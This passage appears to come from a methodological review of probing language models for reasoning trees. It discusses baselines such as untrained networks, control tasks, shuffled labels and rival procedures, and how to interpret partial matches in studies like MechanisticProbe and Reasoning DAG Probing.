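The formula is undefined when the baseline is 100. On ProofWriter problems with only two statements, the published height score for LLaMA is 100. The untrained LLaMA also scored 100, so the formula gives 0/0, and these scores provide no evidence about the effect of training.

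### MechanisticProbe's scores for LLaMA

Hou and colleagues report these normalised scores for the language tasks. "Prompted" means LLaMA's prompt included four worked examples, and "depth" means the depth of the reasoning tree.

| Problems | Useful statements: prompted | Useful statements: fine-tuned | Heights: prompted | Heights: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, depth 0 | 57.2 | 49.1 | – | – |
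| ProofWriter, depth 1, 4 statements | 44.8 | 48.1 | 93.3 | 96.2 |
| ProofWriter, depth 1, 12 statements | 26.2 | 32.7 | 77.6 | 93.5 |
| ProofWriter, depth 1, 24 statements | 9.4 | 17.3 | 80.3 | 94.4 |
| ARC, depth 1 | 97.5 | – | 61.7 | – |
| ARC, depth 2 | 96.5 | – | 53.4 | – |

The height scores on ProofWriter are much higher than the selection scores, but the probe is told which statements are useful before it assigns heights. With 24 statements, the prompted model's raw selection score is 53.25, less than five points above the untrained model's 48.40. A decoder that had to find the useful statements itself would rarely recover the whole tree, despite the height score of 80.3.

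LLaMA still answers 86% of these problems correctly. It may use the right statements in a way that doesn't show up in the head-averaged attention from the question's tokens. It may also reach some answers without using those statements.

ARC shows the reverse pattern. The probe identifies the useful statements almost perfectly, although the model answers only about 56% of the questions correctly. The useful statements may be easy to recognise from their wording or their place in the prompt. The untrained LLaMA scored 51.2 on ARC, but its embeddings are random too, so they contain no information about what words mean. A better test would use a model with the learned embeddings and all other weights random, or a baseline that uses only words and positions.

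### Controls with the words alone or the wrong labels

An untrained model changes the network and leaves the text and the reference trees as they are. Other controls change the text or the trees. Zhong and colleagues ran three of them on Reasoning DAG Probing, the method that recovers proof graphs from hidden states:

- **The statement alone.** The model reads the statement without the facts and rules of the problem. A high score would mean that the wording of a statement gives away its place in the proof.
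- **Bag of words.** Word counts replace the hidden states. A high score would mean that the probe needs only to know which words occur.
- **Shuffled labels.** The depths, distances and links are randomly permuted before the probe trains on them. A high score would mean that the probe or the measure produces good results whatever the labels are.

On ProofWriter, the control that used only the statement kept a little of the signal, and the bag-of-words control kept less. With shuffled labels, the correlations fell to about zero and the F1 for links fell to about that of a random decoder. The statement-only and bag-of-words controls did slightly better on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. Zhong and colleagues think this is because ProofWriter's statements are deliberately hard to tell apart, while GSM8K's differ more in their wording.

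Together, these results make a purely lexical explanation unlikely. But Zhong and colleagues don't report results for an untrained model, which would test a possibility that all three controls leave open. In the main experiment, the model reads the whole problem before the statement, so even random layers would mix words from the rules into the statement's hidden states. A probe might then detect that "green" and "young" occur in the same rule, even if the model hasn't drawn any conclusion. Hewitt and Manning's random layer suggests that such mixing can raise probe scores considerably.

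Another missing comparison is a decoder that uses only depth. Of the 6,026 pairs of statements one level apart in Zhong and colleagues' test set, 5,425 have a direct link. Only 518 of the 4,816 pairs two levels apart have one, and the share is lower still for larger gaps. A decoder that knew the true depths and linked every pair one level apart would have a precision of 0.90, a recall of 0.82 and an edge F1 of 0.86, pooled over pairs up to five levels apart. To claim that hidden states contain the links themselves, a researcher should therefore show how much the probes for distance and links add to the depth probe.

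### Control tasks

Shuffled labels are a weak test of what a probe can memorise. Shuffling leaves the same statement or word with no consistent label, so even a very powerful probe has nothing to learn that would help on new problems, and its score falls sharply, as a simple probe's does.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed also training probes on a control task with random labels. Each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. The labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can do well only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

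For computation trees, a researcher could give each input name a random rule for choosing its parent. Suppose a and c always attach to the last item, and b, d and e to the next one. The control tree in the running example then has the links a-f, b-c, c-f, d-e and e-f. If a probe scored 0.90 on the real trees and 0.85 on the control trees, its high score on the real trees could come largely from memorised names. If it scored 0.90 on the real trees but only 0.45 on the control trees, that explanation would be much less plausible.

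Hou and colleagues describe their untrained baseline as a control task and cite Hewitt and Liang, but a control task tests something different, because it randomises the labels instead of the model. Even MechanisticProbe's nearest-neighbour classifier can label a new case by its resemblance to stored ones, so a control task would be worth running here too.

An untrained model can sometimes show that a probe is too flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) studies a method of searching a network for an algorithm. A learned map translates the network's hidden states into the algorithm's variables. Researchers then replace one variable with its value from another input and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would. One task is to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name.

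Untrained language models matched the algorithm in 100% of these checks when the maps were flexible and non-linear, although the models cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm with some map of this kind. The proof does not extend to linear maps. These results are a good reason to keep tree probes simple and to run even causal tests on an untrained model.

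### A trained model that cannot do the task

A trained model encodes a lot of information that an untrained one doesn't, and most of it is unrelated to the calculation. For example, GPT-2 may have learned from ordinary text which numbers are large. A probe could use this to pick out the smallest numbers in a list, and the trained model would then score higher than the untrained one even if it never computed the k-th smallest.

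The pretrained GPT-2 in Hou and colleagues' experiments controls for this. It gets 0% of the answers right but has a normalised selection score of 25.9, so that part of the score can't be evidence of a working procedure. For k = 7, the raw selection scores are 49.28 for the untrained model, 62.40 for the pretrained one and 88.14 for the fine-tuned one. About a third of the fine-tuned model's gain over the untrained model therefore comes from pretraining, before GPT-2 can do the task.

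Making the task harder is another way to get a model that fails. When Hou and colleagues lengthened the lists from 16 numbers to 64, the fine-tuned models' accuracy fell from nearly 100% for small k to about 15% for k = 32. The selection score stayed above 30 throughout, but the height score dropped to 0 at around k = 20. So attention can still favour the right group of numbers when the model can no longer identify the answer within that group.

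A similar control was available for LLaMA. Without worked examples in the prompt, the same weights got about 50% of the ProofWriter questions right, no better than guessing true or false. Hou and colleagues report no probe scores for this setting. Such scores would show how much the probe scores of 78 to 93 for heights depend on the model being able to answer the questions.

### Which controls each study ran

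The table covers the four studies that this section has compared in most detail.

| Control | Hewitt and Manning | Clark and colleagues | Hou and colleagues | Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | One random layer | Learned embeddings kept | All weights random | None |
| Position alone | Adjacent chain | Next word | None | None |
| Words | Word vectors | Word vectors with distances | None | Statement alone, bag of words |
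| Shuffled or random labels | None | None | None | Shuffled |
| Trained model that fails the task | Not applicable | Not applicable | GPT-2 before fine-tuning | None |

The last control does not apply to the two studies of grammar, because parsing was not those models' task. Hou and colleagues needed a positional baseline for ProofWriter and ARC, but not for the k-th smallest task, because its numbers come in random order.

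None of the four randomised the probe itself. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. They fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, or kept them close to random ones, and trained the rest. The score for how interpretable the features are fell only from 0.90 to 0.87, and the score on a test of targeted edits to the model rose from 0.72 to 0.73, so learned features were hardly necessary for a good score. The equivalent for a structural probe is to leave the matrix B random and see how many links the decoder still finds.

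### Is an untrained model too weak a rival?

One could object that beating an untrained network proves very little, since almost anything a model learns should put it ahead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts part of this objection and describes ruling out false findings through this comparison as a low bar.

But some results from trained models are hard to distinguish from those of untrained ones. In one experiment in that paper, probes predicted from BERT's hidden states whether a film review was positive. The probes did much better than random guessing at every layer, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those for 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies. Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders often got similar interpretability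 scores on trained and random networks, especially in larger models.

A trained model may contain and use information even if it scores no better than an untrained one. Parts of speech, for example, are largely recoverable from the word vectors, and they survive a pass through random layers. The comparison measures how much training improves the score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting this improvement rather than the score itself.

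The paper's third experiment shows why it matters which weights are random. Probes on a small Pythia model predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The learned embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. When those embeddings were passed through random layers, the last layer's output still explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the final layers. If the embeddings had been random too, the comparison would have attributed all the geographic information in them to the layers' computation.

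The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of baseline. Heap and colleagues also recorded how many different tokens each feature responds to. In the random networks, features mostly responded to one token or a few, while in the trained model they became less tied to single tokens in later layers. This simple measure showed a difference that did not appear in the interpretability scores. For trees, it makes sense to look for such a difference in the links between intermediate results, since a random network could get many of the links between neighbouring inputs right.

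For a significance test, the researcher decodes trees from B untrained networks and computes

p = (1 + number of untrained networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. The networks need no training, but a learned probe must be retrained on each one.

The objection is right about claims that go beyond training. A low p-value shows that training improved the score, but many things other than the correct procedure could have caused the improvement. A claim about the procedure needs comparisons with systems that share as much as possible with the model, such as the same model before it could do the task, and with the strongest simple baseline, which may not be a network. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, that baseline used word vectors and distances and scored 58%, nearly twice the score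 of the untrained BERT.

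## Reading a partial match

Suppose a decoder has an average span F1 of 0.5 over several hundred problems, clearly higher than any of the baselines. The model may be following about half of the correct procedure, but at least four other situations can produce the same score.

| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| Only the easy links match | Score the harder links on their own |
| The model follows another valid procedure | Score the same trees against each rival procedure |
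| The average mixes full matches with failures | Look at the spread of scores over problems and the share of exact matches |
| The model follows only part of the procedure | See whether the matches stop at the same step in problem after problem |
| The decoder loses information | Run the decoder on a known tree, and test directly for the results it missed |

Several of these can be true at once, and most of the checks reuse trees that the researcher already has.

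### Easy links

Breaking a partial match down by link length separates out the links between neighbouring inputs, which are easy to find from position alone. In reasoning graphs, the easy links usually join statements at neighbouring depths. The table extends the earlier calculation, which used Zhong and colleagues' ProofWriter link counts, to wider gaps in depth. The last column gives the F1 of a rule that is given every statement's true depth and links all pairs separated by no more than the listed number of levels.

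| Levels apart | Pairs | Linked pairs | Share linked | F1 of linking all pairs up to this gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,026 | 5,425 | 90% | 0.86 |
| 2 | 4,816 | 518 | 11% | 0.68 |
| 3 | 3,575 | 365 | 10% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2,342 | 202 | 9% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1,145 | 88 | 8% | 0.54 |

Zhong and colleagues publish the counts but not the F1 scores, so we calculated those by pooling all the pairs in the table. The rule that links only neighbouring levels scores an F1 of 0.86, although it misses all 1,173 longer links. Linking every pair in the table still scores 0.54.

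The 90% share follows largely from defining depth by the longest path. Under that definition, every statement except the conclusion is linked to at least one statement exactly one level deeper. If that level contains only one statement, the link must be to that statement.

The rule that scores 0.86 uses the true depths, which a decoder has to estimate, so 0.86 is not a fair baseline. Zhong and colleagues also trained a probe to predict depth itself instead of only the order, and it ordered the statements about as well as their main probe. A researcher could get a fairer baseline by rounding the depth probe's predictions and linking every pair of statements whose rounded depths differ by one.

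The direct check is a separate score for pairs two or more levels apart. About 10% of these pairs have a link, so guessing among them gives a precision of 0.10. Zhong and colleagues scored each gap separately, but they rescaled each gap's scores to run from 0 at its worst layer to 1 at its best. The rescaled scores show at which layer the longer links are easiest to recover, but not how well the probe recovers them.

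### Another valid procedure

A low score can also mean that the model solves the problem in a different way. *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (Zhang, Hu and Wang, 2025) raises this point about earlier work on reasoning trees. People use different procedures to solve the same task, so finding a tree inside a model doesn't show which procedure the model uses.

In the running example, only two of the 42 binary trees can compute ((a + b) × (c + d)) − (e + f) if every node holds a single number. These are the reference tree and ((((a b)(c d)) e) f), which subtracts e and then f. The decoded tree has a span F1 of 0.5 against the first and 0.25 against the second. It can't compute the expression with one number per node, because its node over c–f would have to pass on c + d and e + f separately so that only c + d is multiplied by a + b. A hidden state could hold both numbers, but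 the node would then no longer stand for one intermediate result.

If all the operators were plus signs, all 42 trees would add the six numbers correctly, but the decoded tree would still score 0.5 against the reference. Accepting any correct tree would not fix this, because every decoder would then get a perfect score.

The researcher should write down specific rival procedures before decoding, work out the tree each one predicts for each problem, and test on problems where the predictions differ. Take the sum 5 + 8 + 2 + 3 + 9 + 1, with the numbers in positions a to f. One procedure adds from left to right and another from right to left. A third first adds neighbours that make ten (8 + 2 and 9 + 1) and then works from left to right. Suppose the model follows this third procedure and the decoder recovers its tree perfectly.

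| Procedure used as the reference | Non-trivial spans | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | a–b, a–c, a–d, a–e | 0.5 |
| Right to left | b–f, c–f, d–f, e–f | 0.25 |
| Tens first | b–c, e–f, a–c, a–d | 1 |

With only the left-to-right reference, the researcher would report a score of 0.5 for a model that follows its own procedure exactly.

The choice of test problems matters as much as the choice of rival procedures. In 8 + 2 + 5 + 3 + 4 + 9, the only neighbours that add up to ten are the first two numbers, so adding tens first and adding from left to right give the same tree. If half of the test problems were like this, the model's average score against the left-to-right tree would be 0.75, which looks like a slightly noisy match. Leaving them out lowers that score to 0.5, while the score for tens first stays at 1. The remaining problems also control for position, because the tens-first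 tree changes with the numbers and no fixed tree can match it on all of them. But each extra rival makes a good match by chance more likely, so the researcher should choose the best-fitting procedure on one set of problems and score it on another.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) used this approach on models that track the order of objects through a series of reshufflings. The grouping of the steps doesn't affect the result, so many trees are valid. For each of four procedures, they worked out in advance what a probe and an intervention on the hidden states should show. If a model updates the order one step at a time, its tree is left-branching, and the maximum number of steps after which a probe can still read off the current order should grow by a fixed amount with each layer. If it combines the steps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on,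 its tree is balanced, and that number should double with each layer.

The models learned either the pairwise procedure or a variant that first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence of step-by-step updating. For eight steps, the balanced tree has a span F1 of only 0.33 against the left-branching one, so a researcher who knew only the step-by-step procedure would have reported a poor match. The learned procedure varied between training runs, so a reference that fits one run may not fit another.

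### Averages that hide two kinds of problem

Useless trees can score above 0, which matters when an average mixes them with perfect ones. Random splitting averages a span F1 of 0.40 on the running example. If the decoder recovers a share x of the trees perfectly and does no better than random splitting on the rest, the average is x + 0.40(1 − x). This equals 0.5 when x is about 0.17, or one problem in six. The normalised score against random splitting is also 0.17, so under this assumption we can read it as the share of problems whose trees the decoder recovers perfectly.

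The share of exact matches would be about 23% in this mixture and 0% if every tree were half right. The 23% includes some chance matches, because random splitting also finds the whole tree once in 15 tries. A plot of the scores for individual problems shows the same difference and takes no extra work.

If the scores do fall into two groups, the next step is to find out what distinguishes the problems. Two obvious candidates are their length and whether the model answered correctly. Zhong and colleagues tracked edge F1 while Qwen3-14B wrote out its reasoning on ProofWriter. Scores started out similar for solutions that ended in right and wrong answers, then rose steadily for the right ones and stayed fairly flat for the wrong ones. An average over all the solutions would describe neither group. The cause of the difference is less clear, since the hidden states also reflect what the model has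 already written, and a good solution states more of the correct steps.

A model can also use different procedures for different inputs. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, studied this in a GPT-2 that they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without errors. They used the interchange intervention, a test that *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) also illustrates with a sum of three numbers. It works as follows:

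1. The researcher picks a procedure, such as adding X and Y first, and a part of the hidden states that might hold X + Y.
2. The model runs on two problems, for example 2 + 3 + 4 and 5 + 1 + 7.
3. The researcher copies that part of the hidden states from the second run into the first.
4. If it holds X + Y and the model uses it, the answer to the first problem changes from 9 to 10, because 5 + 1 has replaced 2 + 3.

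The score is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. Pîslar and colleagues searched each layer for the 256-dimensional part that worked best for each procedure. Up to layer 4, they could swap X, Y and Z separately, so the model had not yet added anything. By layer 11, they could swap only the complete sum. Between these layers, adding X and Y first fitted better than the other two orders, probably because the model has access to X but not Z when it processes Y. None of the three orders fitted completely.

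They point out that a success rate of 70% is hard to interpret, because the procedure might be mostly right or thoroughly misleading. They therefore divide the inputs among several procedures, so that each has to explain only the inputs it fits. In a second task, GPT-2 evaluated logical expressions such as ¬(¬X ∧ Y). One procedure evaluates the bracket and then negates the result. The other first rewrites the expression as X ∨ ¬Y, using De Morgan's laws. At layer 10, one combination that included a step from the De Morgan procedure perfectly fitted 88% of the 64 possible inputs, while neither of its parts fitted even half.

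When Pîslar and colleagues required only 80% of swaps to succeed, every account they tested could be assigned all 64 inputs, so the threshold was too low to tell the accounts apart. Dividing the inputs can also mislead, because a procedure will look good on inputs that a researcher chose for their good fit. New swaps on the same inputs can show whether the division is reliable.

The variant procedure of Li, Guo and Andreas is an even simpler case. They change the first reshuffling, which changes the answer, and then restore some of the original hidden states. Under the variant, restoring the states at certain layers should bring back the original answer completely if the change preserves whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and not at all otherwise. Recovery should therefore average 50% over both kinds of change, although no single case is half recovered.

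### Part of the procedure

A model that follows only part of the procedure should get the early steps right and go wrong at about the same point in every problem. An intermediate result also depends on the results below it in the tree, so a decoded tree that contains a–d but not c–d is weak evidence of a partly completed calculation.

In the running example, a–b, c–d and e–f are all first steps, but the decoder found only a–b and e–f. A model that had stopped after the first round of additions would have added all three pairs. One tree is not enough to tell whether the model stopped early, but if c–d were missing in hundreds of problems, stopping early would not alone explain why the model adds two of the pairs and not the third.

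The k-th smallest task of Hou and colleagues gives a clearer example. They gave their probe the attention from fine-tuned GPT-2, adding one layer at a time. The probe could identify the k smallest numbers from the first few layers, but it could not reliably pick out the answer among them until layer 10. On much longer lists, as described earlier, the second step, picking out the answer, failed while the first still partly worked. The failure therefore came at the step the model completes last, as we would expect if it had carried out only part of the procedure.

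The path-finding network of Brinkmann and colleagues shows that a model can stop following a procedure and still get the right answer. It finds the complete path in 99.7% of new trees. With six layers it can climb at most five levels from the goal, so on longer paths it also uses partial paths stored at other tokens. Replacing these with partial paths from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four steps, very little effect on paths of five steps, and a large effect on longer paths.

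The network also has a shortcut, in which its last two layers find the children of the current node and favour those that are not leaves. Trees with long paths tend to have few branches, so this often leaves only one option. A decoder for the climbing procedure would recover all of it on short paths but only part of it on long ones, even though the network's answers would be hardly any more or less accurate. Reporting the score separately for each path length would reveal this difference, which an overall average would hide.

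### Information lost by the decoder

The decoder may miss some results in the reference tree even if the model computes all of them. Top-down splitting, for instance, is sensitive to small errors in the gap distances. In the running example, the distances behind the two trees differ only between d and e, at 1.0 for the reference tree and 0.5 for the decoded one. An error in a single distance can therefore make the decoder miss half of the spans. Even a drop from 1.0 to 0.8 lowers span F1 to 0.75.

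A researcher can measure this loss by taking distances or attention weights that encode a known tree, adding a realistic amount of noise, and running the decoder on them. To choose the amount of noise, the researcher can measure how much the real values vary when the prompt changes in ways that don't affect the calculation. If the decoder scores only 0.6 on these artificial inputs, then 0.5 on the real model is close to the best we can expect. If it scores 0.98, this kind of noise doesn't explain the 0.5.

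This test doesn't cover information that the decoder never receives. MechanisticProbe averages attention over all heads in a layer, though Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may have different functions. A decoder that reads only the last token would miss the partial paths that Brinkmann and colleagues' network stores elsewhere. Small networks like this one, whose procedures researchers have worked out by other means, are therefore good test cases for a new decoder.

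A researcher can use an interchange intervention to look for a missing result directly. Suppose the running example is ((1 + 2) × (3 + 4)) − (5 + 6), which equals 10, and the decoded tree has no node for c + d, here 3 + 4. The researcher picks a part of the hidden states that might hold this sum and replaces it with the same part from a problem in which c + d is 9. If the answer changes to 3 × 9 − 11, or 16, the model uses information about c and d from that part, and the decoder may have missed a real step.

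The same change would occur if that part held separate copies of c and d. To rule this out, the researcher should also try to swap c without d. If this works, the model has not yet added c and d there. The search must also use simple maps, since Sutter and colleagues showed that very flexible maps can find any procedure in any network.

### Networks that do without the expected tree

The tree-building networks mentioned with ListOps need no decoder. Researchers trained several of these networks only on the answers to a task, hoping they would learn useful trees. These experiments show what can happen to the tree score when training does not specify the network's procedure.

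Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, trained two such networks, ST-Gumbel and RL-SPINN, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Nangia and Bowman tested the same two kinds of network on ListOps, a set of nested calculations on digits that should require the right tree. The table gives the best run's accuracy, the mean F1 against the reference trees, and the mean F1 between trees from different runs.

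| Task | Network | Accuracy | Tree F1 | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | ST-Gumbel | 69.5% | 19.0 | 49.9 |
| Sentence pairs | RL-SPINN | 67.3% | 13.2 | 92.7 |
| Sentence pairs | Similar network, trained to parse | 68.1% | 54.3 | 73.2 |
| Sentence pairs | Random trees | – | 21.3 | 32.6 |
| ListOps | ST-Gumbel | 61.0% | 44.5 | 32.3 |
| ListOps | RL-SPINN | 64.8% | 39.8 | 30.8 |
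| ListOps | Random trees | – | 24.2 | 30.1 |

On sentence pairs, ST-Gumbel was more accurate than the network that had learned to parse, although ST-Gumbel's trees were slightly less like the reference trees than random trees were. An LSTM, which reads the words in order, reached 69.1%. When Williams and colleagues gave a network ready-made trees, it got 68.2% right with trees from a standard parser and 68.0% with random trees. Success on this task is therefore no evidence that a network uses grammatical trees.

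Agreement between runs helps to interpret the low tree scores, but it doesn't show that a model has found a good grammar of its own. RL-SPINN's trees barely changed from run to run, but they had an F1 of 95.0 against left-branching trees, so the model had mostly learned to add one word at a time. ST-Gumbel's trees agreed across runs more than random trees do, partly because of simple patterns. They grouped the first two words of a sentence in 77% of cases, compared with about half for random trees. They also tended to be shallow, which Williams and colleagues suggest may help because each word passes through fewer steps on its way to the result.

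A model can learn the reference trees at least partly without examples of them. When Htut and colleagues trained PRPN to predict the next word, its trees for the same kind of sentences had a median F1 of 46 to 49 against a standard parser's trees, while random trees scored 27.

The ListOps results are different because neither network solved the task. A network given the reference trees got 98.7% of the answers right. The LSTM, which used no trees, reached 74.4% and beat both networks that built their own. The tree scores look better than on sentence pairs, but left-branching trees score 41.6 on ListOps, above RL-SPINN's average and just below ST-Gumbel's. Trees from different runs agreed with each other hardly more than random trees do. Nangia and Bowman conclude that the networks did not learn a consistent way of parsing.

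On ListOps, a large difference in tree score can come with a small difference in accuracy. The best run of the larger RL-SPINN model had a tree F1 of 71.1 and an accuracy of 64.8%, while the best run of the smaller one had a tree F1 of 32.1 and an accuracy of 62.3%. Learning the right tree can still help on this task, since *Ordered Memory* later got nearly perfect trees and answers in all three of its runs.

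For transformers, researchers can compare runs in the same way if the model is small enough to train several times. With a large model, they can compare the trees for different versions of a problem, such as the same calculation with other numbers. If the trees agree with each other but score low against the reference, this suggests that the model uses a consistent procedure the researcher hasn't thought of, unless the trees match one of the positional baselines. Low agreement between the trees suggests that the decoder is noisy or that the model has no settled procedure.

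### Does the model use the matched part?

Hidden states and attention contain a lot of information that has no effect on the answer, so even a correct match does not show that the model uses the structure the decoder found. Hou et al. and Zhong et al. used quite different tests of whether the model uses it.

Hou and colleagues removed attention heads from GPT-2 after fine-tuning it on the k-th smallest task. For each head, they calculated how its average attention is distributed over the numbers' size ranks and over the positions in the list. They measured the spread of each distribution by its entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of attention that each size rank or position receives. The entropy is 0 if all the attention goes to one rank and highest if every rank gets the same share. They removed the heads with the lowest entropy first.

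Removing the 10% of heads that focused most on particular sizes sharply reduced accuracy, but removing the 40% that focused most on particular positions made little difference. For k = 1, accuracy stayed high even without 90% of these heads. Hou and colleagues conclude that the model reasons by following the tree in its attention.

The experiment shows that the model needs the heads that respond to size, and the position heads are a useful comparison because removing them also damages the network. But any procedure for finding the k-th smallest number has to use size. A model that followed a different tree, such as counting how many numbers are smaller than each candidate, would probably fail in the same way without those heads. To test the tree itself, a researcher would have to disturb one step and predict the resulting wrong answer, as an interchange intervention does.

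Their second test used LLaMA on ProofWriter, with four worked examples in the prompt. They drew 2,048 random samples of 64 to 128 problems and calculated accuracy and both probe scores for each. Accuracy correlated at 0.71 with the score for heights and at 0.27 with the score for selecting useful statements. The height score thus accounts for about half of the variation in accuracy between samples, and the selection score for about 7%. The two probe scores were almost uncorrelated.

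A correlation of 0.71 is substantial, but problem difficulty could affect both accuracy and the height score. As problems grow from 4 to 24 statements, LLaMA's accuracy falls from 95% to 86% and its height score from 93 to 80. A sample with more short problems would therefore tend to score higher on both. Calculating the correlation separately for each number of statements would remove this influence. The 2,048 samples also share many problems, so they provide far less independent evidence than 2,048 samples with no problems in common.

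Hou and colleagues also negated one useless statement in each problem, which shouldn't change the answer. Accuracy fell by around 10% where the height score had been below 0.7 and rose by around 4% where it had been high. This makes the height score a useful sign of reliable answers, but easier problems could again explain both the high scores and the reliability.

The selection score is weaker evidence of a procedure, because GPT-2 already scores up to 26 on it before fine-tuning, when it gets none of the answers right. Even then, its attention distinguishes numbers by size to some extent, and in layer 11 it often slightly favours the largest.

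Zhong and colleagues took 121 ProofWriter problems that Qwen3-4B had answered wrongly and kept the first 384 tokens of each written solution. In this text, they located the statements that belong to the correct proof. They then changed the hidden states of those statements at layer 21, by at most 0.1% of the states' size, in the direction that brought the probes' predictions closer to the correct graph. The model then continued each solution three times.

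| Intervention after token | Right answers, originally wrong problems | Right answers, originally correct problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 of 363 | 332 of 363 |
| 384 | 63 of 363 | 331 of 363 |
| 384 and 1,024 | 71 of 363 | 336 of 363 |
| 384, 1,024 and 2,048 | 73 of 363 | 334 of 363 |

The 47 right answers without any intervention come from randomness in the continuation. One intervention raises the success rate from 13% to 17%, and three raise it to 20%, while results on the originally correct problems hardly change. These results are the most direct evidence so far that the structure the probes found affects what a large model does.

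The evidence is still modest. If all 363 attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about −1 to 10 percentage points for one intervention and from about 2 to 13 for three. Treating the three attempts at each problem as related could widen or narrow these intervals.

The only baseline is no intervention. A random change of the same size, or a change towards the graph of a different proof, would show whether the correct graph matters or whether any small disturbance helps a model recover from a bad start. The direction of the change also depends on each problem's correct graph, which marks one statement as the conclusion, so the change may reveal something about the answer as well as the structure. The intervention also adjusts depth, distance and links together. Repeating it with the depth probe alone would show whether the links contribute anything. They may not,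 because a high share of linked pairs are at neighbouring depths.
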